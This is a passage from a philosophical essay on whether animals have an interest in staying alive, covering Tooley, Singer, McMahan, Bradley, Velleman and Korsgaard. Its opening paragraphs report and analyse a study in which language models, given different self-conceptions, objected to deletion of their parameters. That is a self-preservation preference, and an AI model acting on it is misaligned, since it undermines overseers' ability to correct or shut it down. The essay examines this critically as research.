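But the models had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people who are about to die usually object. A model that had picked up this pattern would only need to learn what "I" refers to in order to apply it to parameters or a process. Hao and Ho interpret the training as redirecting resistance towards one thing and away from others, rather than increasing it overall. On that reading, the models already tended to protect something, and the self-conception determined what they protected.

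These choices also fall well short of showing concern. The models answered questions about imaginary situations, had no tools, and gained or lost nothing by their answers. An actor will try to save a letter on stage if his character will die when it is burned, and would try to burn it if the script made the character long for death. Hao and Ho don't claim that the models have experiences, and they didn't test whether the preferences carry over to other behaviour. They also trained each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

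To find out what the self-conception contributes, researchers could train a model from the beginning on text in which speakers accurately foresee their own ends and are as likely to welcome them as to resist them, then teach it one of the five conceptions. If the model still refused to let its parameters be deleted, claim 3 would have some support. If it accepted their deletion as readily as before, the refusals in Hao and Ho's experiment probably depended on what the models had learned from people who wanted to live.

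## Does an interest in staying alive depend on foreseeing one's future?

A cow can have an interest in staying alive even if she has no concern for her own survival, because the interest requires only that living on would be good for her. So a farmer deciding whether to slaughter her can't settle the matter by finding out whether she is afraid of dying. But several philosophers have argued that we have no strong reason to spare a creature that can't think of itself as having a future.

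Some of them deny that such a creature has a right to life. Others say that it loses nothing, or very little, by dying. These are separate claims, since a cow could lose a great deal by dying and still have no right to life.

### Tooley on the right to life

In *Abortion and Infanticide*, Tooley (1972) argued that an organism has a serious right to life only if it has the concept of a self that continues through time as a subject of experiences, and believes it is such a self. This requirement resembles Locke's definition of a person, but Tooley uses "person" to mean a being with a serious right to life.

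Tooley's argument starts with rights in general. If a woman asks a friend to scrap her car, the friend doesn't violate her right to the car by scrapping it. Tooley infers that the obligations attached to a right depend on what its owner wants. On his analysis, someone has a right to something if they are a subject of experiences, they are capable of desiring the thing, and others would be obligated not to deprive them of it if they did desire it. A weightier obligation can override this one. The first condition excludes a machine that looks for a socket when its battery is low.

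Tooley then asks what the right to life protects. Suppose someone reprogrammed a man's brain, replacing his memories, beliefs and personality with completely different ones. His body would live on, but Tooley thinks we would say that this had destroyed the man and violated his right to life. He concludes that the right must be a right to go on existing as a subject of experiences. He also holds that nobody can desire something without the concepts needed to understand it, so a creature with no concept of a continuing subject can't desire to go on being one. On his analysis, it can't have a right to life either.

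He thinks this explains how people feel about newborn kittens. Most people would be much more shocked by someone who tortured a kitten for an hour than by someone who killed it painlessly, although they think it worse to kill an adult human than to torture him for an hour. A kitten can want a pain to stop without any idea of itself as lasting, so it can have a right not to be tortured without having a right to life.

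Tooley's condition is different from having a projected self-model. K.C. met the condition because he knew that he had a past and a future, although he couldn't picture the next day. A vole that predicted how much fat it would have at dawn might not meet the condition, because it could make that prediction without any concept of a subject of experiences.

### Sleepers and newborns

People in dreamless sleep don't seem to desire anything, but they still have a right to life. Tooley saw this problem, along with two others. A temporarily depressed man may say that he wants to die, and another man may let people sacrifice him because they have convinced him that the gods will reward him. Tooley therefore revised his analysis so that one can also violate a person's right to something if the person *would* desire it now were he not emotionally unbalanced, temporarily unconscious or conditioned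 to want the opposite.

A newborn baby would also want to live if she were older. Tooley replies that the sleeper, unlike the baby, already has the concept needed for that desire, much as a sleeping pianist still knows how to play. He concluded that infanticide is permissible shortly after birth, and suggested a week as a provisional limit until psychologists could say when babies acquire the concept. Tooley has also stated this conclusion more tentatively, because research on the developing brain could change it.

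Someone might lose the concept of a continuing self in a coma and later recover it. According to *Philosophical aspects of the abortion debate*, Tooley has also given a looser condition, which requires only that the individual have this concept at some time. This would protect the coma patient, but it would also protect a baby unless "some time" is limited to the present and past.

Tooley uses another kitten example to argue that killing a creature isn't wrong just because it would later develop certain abilities. He imagines a chemical that makes a kitten grow into a cat that can think and talk like an adult human. In his view, nobody would have a duty to inject kittens with it, and its existence wouldn't make killing an ordinary kitten any worse. He also holds that stopping a process is no worse than declining to start it, when the motive is the same and neither choice takes much effort.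 He concludes that if someone injected a kitten by accident, it would be permissible to kill the kitten before it developed those abilities. He sees no relevant difference between this kitten and a human baby.

Many people deny that if it is acceptable not to start a process, it is also acceptable to stop it. Tooley supports the inference with the case of a man who wants his enemy dead and gladly lets a bomb kill him, though he could easily have warned him. This does seem as bad as shooting him. But the enemy already has a right to life, and the example doesn't show that not starting and stopping are equivalent when the question is who has that right.

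The car example also has a simpler explanation, which is that the owner has waived her right. On this view, others must leave her car alone unless she gives them permission. A baby can't give anyone permission to kill her, so she keeps her right to life. Tooley's account has trouble with a small child who inherits an estate but can't yet understand what an estate is. He says she will have a right to it when she is mature but doesn't have one now. He can still condemn someone who steals it, because the theft wrongs the adult she will become. But this reasoning doesn't apply to killing her as a baby, because then there will be no such adult. *Beyond infanticide* argues that accounts like Tooley's, which permit infanticide, also fail to prohibit considerably worse acts.

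Tooley was more worried about adult animals. He didn't think having a concept requires language, so an animal might conceive of itself as a continuing subject and have no way of telling us. If many do, he wrote, we are "murdering innocent persons". Experiments on planning in jays and apes don't show that these animals have this concept of themselves, because the results can be explained without foresight.

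### Singer on replaceable animals

The philosopher Peter Singer drew a similar line in *Practical Ethics* (1979). He defined persons as rational beings who are aware of themselves as distinct beings with a past and a future, while merely conscious beings can feel pleasure and pain but lack this awareness. He was then a preference utilitarian and judged actions by how well they satisfied the preferences of everyone affected. In a later passage that Bradley quotes in *Is Death Bad for a Cow?*, Singer says that beings who understand that they exist over time can have preferences about the future, so they "have more to lose" than beings who don't.

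Singer also argued that merely conscious beings are replaceable. Suppose a farmer painlessly kills a hen that would have had three more pleasant years, then hatches another that will have three equally pleasant years and wouldn't otherwise have existed. The world contains as much pleasure as if the first hen had lived, so on this view the farmer has done nothing wrong. The argument doesn't justify factory farming, because the animals' lives aren't pleasant. It doesn't usually justify hunting either, because shooting a duck doesn't cause another to hatch.

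The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that the same reasoning makes persons replaceable, since a new person's satisfied preferences could make up for a dead person's thwarted ones. Singer first answered that a thwarted preference is like an unpaid debt, which creating and satisfying a new preference doesn't cancel. But everyone dies with some preferences unsatisfied, so this seemed to imply that having a child is always bad. Singer later compared a person's life to a journey instead. Killing someone who has planned and prepared for the journey wastes that effort, and another traveller's arrival doesn't make up for it.

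Replaceability doesn't show that the hen has no interest in continued life. The second hen's pleasure has to make up for the pleasure the first hen would have had. If a farmer killed the first hen and hatched no other, there would be less pleasure in the world, on Singer's account. On this argument, the first hen loses something, but a benefit to another hen can balance her loss.

The American philosopher Gary Varner thought two categories were too few. In *Personhood, Ethics, and Animal Cognition* (2012), he reserved "person" for beings that see their lives as a story, which he thought required language. Between persons and merely sentient animals he put near-persons, which have a conscious sense of their own past, present and future but can't tell a story about it. His candidates included great apes, elephants and scrub-jays. He thought near-persons deserve more protection than merely sentient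 animals but less than persons. If the simpler explanations of the jays' behaviour are correct, the jays would drop to the lowest category. It is odd for the seriousness of killing a bird to depend on whether it hid food out of foresight or habit.

### What an animal loses by dying

Don Marquis's *Why Abortion Is Immoral* (1989) gives a different account of why killing is wrong. Marquis argued that killing an adult is wrong because the victim loses all the experiences, activities and enjoyments that would have made up the rest of his life. As in Nagel's view of death, the victim needn't have thought about what he loses, so the account applies to sleepers and newborns without changes. It also applies to fetuses, as Marquis intended. He left open whether some animals have futures enough like ours that killing them is wrong for the same reason.

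Bradley applies this kind of reasoning to cows, and asks only whether death is bad for them. He argues that death is bad for an individual if it makes her life as a whole go less well than it otherwise would have. Pleasure makes a cow's life go better, and some cows would have had more pleasure than pain if they had lived, so death is bad for those cows. On this view, the size of the loss depends on how much good life remains, and farmed animals often have a lot left. A pig can live for about 15 years, but farmers usually kill it at around six months.

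Some philosophers think death is bad only for someone with a certain kind of desire. Bernard Williams called a desire categorical if it isn't conditional on being alive, and so can give a person a reason to go on living. A woman who is tired of life may want painkillers while she is alive, but that desire gives her no reason to stay alive. Christopher Belshaw argues that death isn't bad for a creature that has no categorical desires.

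Bradley replies that a cow can have categorical desires. Suppose a cannonball kills a cow as she walks towards some grass. She wanted the grass, and there is no reason to think she wanted it only on condition that she was alive. Bradley also doubts that categorical desires are necessary for death to be bad for someone. If the woman who is tired of life would have recovered her interest in things within a few days, her death seems bad for her because of what she would have come to want and enjoy, although she wants none of it now.

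Bradley is less convincing when he adds that satisfying her future desires would itself be good for her. Parfit imagined that you are given an addictive drug that is neither pleasant nor harmful, and then a free dose every morning. You would form and satisfy a strong desire each day, but few people would think this made your life better. If the woman's recovery is good for her, it is more likely because she will enjoy things again, an explanation that also applies to a cow that never thinks beyond the next patch of grass.

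According to Bradley, Ruth Cigman holds that death is a misfortune only for a creature that understands death as the permanent end of its possible future, or has considered that idea and rejected it in favour of immortality. As Bradley points out, this implies that death isn't bad for toddlers. But many things are bad for individuals who can't understand why, as lead in drinking water is for a baby.

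A cow may lose more than pleasure when it dies. In *The Badness of Death for Sociable Cattle*, Story argues that death is bad for a person when it destroys rich and meaningful relationships, and that cattle can have relationships similar enough for their deaths to be bad in the same way. A cow could value another cow's company without expecting to have it next year.

### McMahan's discount

If the loss from dying depended only on how much good life one would have had, the worst time to die would be immediately after coming into existence. McMahan (2015), in *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death*, finds this hard to believe. Many people think we begin to exist at conception. If they are right, then on this view a fertilised egg that died before it had any experiences would suffer a greater misfortune than a woman who died at twenty.

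McMahan's solution, which he developed in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), is to discount future goods according to how strongly the individual would be psychologically connected to herself when she enjoyed them. Those connections include plans and desires about that time, and memories that she would then have of the present. He calls what remains after the discount her time-relative interest in living. For example:

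| | Good years lost | Weight | Discounted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman | 40 | 0.9 | 36 |
| A cow | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |

The weights are invented, and nobody knows how to measure them. Using a single weight is also a simplification. Connections usually weaken with time, so a creature's later years should count for less than its earlier ones. But the table shows how much the discount can matter. The woman's loss is four times the cow's without the discount (40 versus 10) and 36 times the cow's with it.

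The idea comes from Parfit's account of what matters in survival. He distinguished direct connections, such as remembering a conversation or carrying out an old intention, from the overlapping chains of such connections that link an old man to the boy he was. Parfit thought it could be reasonable to care less about a part of one's future if one will have few direct connections to it. McMahan uses this reasoning to judge how bad a death is for the one who dies.

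On this account, foresight strengthens an interest in staying alive, but other things do too. K.C. couldn't imagine his future and would never remember his present, so he lacked two of the connections that most people have to their later selves. It would be hard to accept that his death therefore mattered much less. McMahan could reply that K.C. kept his character, his knowledge and his attachments to people, and that these also connected him to his later self. If so, an animal that kept its habits and companions would also have more than a very weak interest in staying alive.

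The discount causes trouble when an animal's future contains both suffering and happiness. In one of McMahan's cases, an animal will soon die painlessly unless someone saves it, and saving it will cause a few days of moderate suffering. It will then live for five neutral years, followed by ten very happy ones. Suppose the suffering is worth −20 and counts in full, while the happiness is worth +100 but is multiplied by 0.1. The total is −20 + 10 = −10, so on this theory it is better to let the animal die. McMahan then reverses the order, so that the animal will be moderately happy for a few days and suffer intensely years later. The total is now +20 − 10 = +10, so it is better to save the animal, even though its suffering will be five times as great as its happiness.

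Harman (2011), in *The Moral Significance of Animal Pain and Animal Death*, describes a horse called Tommy who will suffer for two weeks if he has an operation, and then have 15 healthy years. Without it, he will be comfortable for five years, then suffer horribly for several months and die. Harman thinks that McMahan's theory wrongly advises against the operation because it discounts the distant suffering. McMahan answers that Tommy will be alive in five years either way and will then have a strong interest in not suffering, and that we should consider his future interests as well as his present ones.

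This reply doesn't help with the animal that will suffer later if someone saves it, because it will have that later interest only if it lives. McMahan therefore adds a principle that many people accept about having children: if a child would have a miserable life, that is a reason not to have her, but if she would have a happy life, that isn't a reason to have her. McMahan suggests that when an animal has no psychological connection to its future, keeping it alive is like bringing a new animal into existence. Its future suffering is then a reason not to save it, whatever the order of events. Happiness can still offset suffering, but it isn't a reason to save the animal.

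It follows that if a cow had no psychological connection to her future, the prospect of ten happy years would give us no reason, for her sake, to keep her alive. McMahan also considers a weaker version of the principle, on which the prospect of happiness gives us some reason to keep her alive. Bradley doubts that cows lack all connection to their future, since they do things that take time to complete, such as escaping over a fence, which would be hard without any such connection.

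A defender of the deprivation view can object to the discount. A vole that lives until spring won't enjoy the sun any less because it has forgotten the winter. McMahan can accept this and reply that he is asking what it is reasonable to want for the vole's sake *now*, while the deprivation view is about how well its life goes as a whole. To choose between them, we have to decide whether the life of a creature like a vole has a value as a whole.

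### Can a cow's life go well?

In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), Velleman denied that a cow's life has a value as a whole. He distinguishes how well off someone is at a moment from how well her life goes. How well a person's life goes depends partly on how its moments fit together, for instance on whether her early sacrifices pay off. A couple who repair their marriage may have a better life than if they had separated and been just as happy with other people, because the effort they had already put into the marriage wasn't wasted.

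Velleman assumes that a cow can't think of herself as lasting through time. She can enjoy the grass now, but she can't care about having two good days instead of one. He also holds that nothing can be good in itself for a creature that can't care about it. If both claims are true, a cow's good moments don't add up to anything that is good for her, so a longer life doesn't give her more total well-being, and she has no life story that death could make worse. He concludes that death can harm a person but not a cow.

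Velleman denies that a total can be good for the cow just because she can care about each of its parts. To add up her good moments, we have to decide how much better two are than one, and he thinks this is a further judgment about what is good for her. If she must be able to care about a single moment for it to be good for her, he sees no reason to exempt the total.

Bradley objects that Velleman's view has bizarre results. If a cow could spend the rest of her life either in constant torture or happy and free, Velleman seems committed to saying that neither future is better for her as a whole. Bradley thinks that a cow's life can be good simply because its parts are, just as being happy is good for a class of children even though the class itself can't care about anything. He allows that a story of failure and recovery may have value only for someone who can think about her life.

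Velleman might answer that the happy future's better moments are reason enough to choose it for the cow, without adding them up, but this comparison is impossible when one option is death, which contains no moments. Yet if a cow faces a year of agony that nobody can relieve, most people think it would be better for her to die painlessly today. That judgment has to be about the year as a whole. If a year of agony can make living on worse for a cow than dying, it is hard to see why a year of contentment couldn't make it better. Someone could treat the two differently by appealing to McMahan's principle about having children, but they would then need to explain why an existing cow is like one that nobody has bred.

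### Korsgaard on an animal's own good

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher in the Kantian tradition, bases an animal's good on how it functions rather than on individual moments in its life. *Précis of fellow creatures* (Korsgaard 2022) summarises her book *Fellow Creatures* (2018), which starts from Aristotle's idea that an organism's function is to survive and reproduce. Whatever helps it do this is good for it, as sharpening is good for a knife. But an animal also has a conscious point of view, and pursues what helps it function as the goal of its own actions. Korsgaard thinks this makes things good or bad *for* the animal in a way that nothing is for a knife. Since an animal's functioning well is much the same as its life, she concludes that "life itself is the good".

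Korsgaard, like Jonas, thinks that an organism's good depends on what it does to stay alive. Jonas was willing to include single cells, but Korsgaard requires consciousness. On her view, a conscious vole that froze to death in the log would lose its good whether or not it had foreseen the night. She thinks pleasure is both part of that good and a way of perceiving it, since pleasure guides a healthy animal to what it needs.

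Korsgaard's view also blocks the replaceability argument. She holds that whatever is good must be good for someone, and that we can't add up goods across different creatures. The second hen's three years are good for that hen but do nothing for the first. By the same reasoning, she thinks it makes no sense to say that people are more important than animals, because there is no neutral point of view from which to rank them.

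In *Animal Selves and the Good*, Korsgaard nevertheless says that some animals' selves can be more unified than others', and that some things may be both better and worse for animals whose selves are more unified. This lets her explain why we might save a person before a mouse without saying that the person is more important. It also brings her closer to McMahan, because thinking about the future is one way a self can be unified over time.

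Even if functioning well is good for an animal, staying alive may not always be. A female octopus typically stops eating while she guards her eggs and dies around the time they hatch. If her function includes reproducing, she functions well by doing something that kills her. An animal in constant pain may also be able to eat and breed for years, but it's doubtful that every extra year would be good for it. Korsgaard can say that pain is a failure to function well, but then an animal's good isn't quite the same as staying alive.

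### What animals understand about death

Bradley mentions a cow that jumped a fence on the way to a slaughterhouse and ran far. He thinks a desire to live is a reasonable explanation, but she may only have wanted to escape the noise and the smell, as a vole wants to escape an owl.

The philosopher Susana Monsó argues that understanding death takes less than people usually suppose. On her account, an animal has a minimal concept of death if it grasps that a dead individual no longer does the things that living ones do, and that this is permanent. It doesn't need to know that everything dies or that it will die itself. Ants remove their dead, but that alone doesn't show that they have this concept. The biologist E. O. Wilson and his colleagues found that ants carry to the refuse pile anything that smells of oleic acid, a chemical dead ants give off, even a live ant that is still struggling.

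Monsó thinks that predators are more likely to have a concept of death, since they kill often and need to know when their prey can no longer escape. In *Playing Possum* (2024), she discusses the opossum, which responds to a threat by going limp, letting its tongue hang out and giving off a smell of decay. She argues that such a detailed imitation of a corpse would be hard to explain unless predators had some concept of death. A sceptic could say that the display could evolve just because predators avoid rotten meat and lose interest in things that don't move.

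A fox might know that the vole in its mouth will never move again without realizing that the same will happen to itself. Even if it did realize this, it might not mind, since foreseeing one's own death isn't enough to make one care about it. Evidence that animals flee from danger or understand death is therefore not evidence that they want to go on living. But if Marquis and Bradley are right, an animal can have an interest in continued life without any of these abilities.

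### What self-awareness adds

Browning and Veit (2025), in *Self-Awareness and Personhood in Non-Human Animals*, think that any animal that can suffer has moral status, meaning that its interests count for its own sake. On their view, an animal's suffering matters because it matters to the animal, which doesn't require the animal to have a concept of itself. They note that a stricter standard would also exclude some humans. But they accept that self-awareness may entitle an animal to greater consideration, and that it affects how the animal can suffer.

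Some writers say that any sentient animal can feel pain, fear and hunger, but that probably only self-aware animals feel boredom, loneliness, shame, guilt and hopelessness. This is plausible for shame and guilt, which involve a view of oneself, but less clear for boredom. In 2012, Rebecca Meagher and Georgia Mason reported that mink in bare cages approached all kinds of things, including unpleasant ones, more quickly than mink in more interesting cages. If those mink were bored, a lack of stimulation may have been enough to cause it, without self-awareness.

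Self-awareness can also make suffering easier to bear. A woman at the dentist can tell herself that the drilling will be over in a minute. A dog at the vet's may be unable to do this, so a brief pain could be worse for the dog while it lasts. But the woman may also have suffered from dread since she made the appointment. Foresight therefore doesn't consistently make an animal's suffering matter more or less.

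Browning and Veit define personhood as a set of abilities that give an individual a lasting sense of self, with goals over time. They think it comes in degrees, and that some apes, elephants and whales may have it. Courts have been less willing to consider degrees. In 2022, a New York court did not dispute that elephants are intelligent, but it ruled five to two that Happy, the first elephant to pass the mirror test, could not use a legal remedy against unlawful detention because the remedy applies only to human beings.

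Browning and Veit combine the deprivation view of death's harm with a view closer to Singer's. Death harms any sentient animal that would have had a good future, and it harms persons further by thwarting their plans and their desire for a future. Foresight is therefore a reason to think a death worse, but it doesn't by itself determine which of two deaths is worse. A young dog with ten good years ahead may lose more than a woman with a week to live, although only the woman has plans. Even with the invented weights used for the woman and the cow, the dog's loss would be 1 and hers about 0.02.
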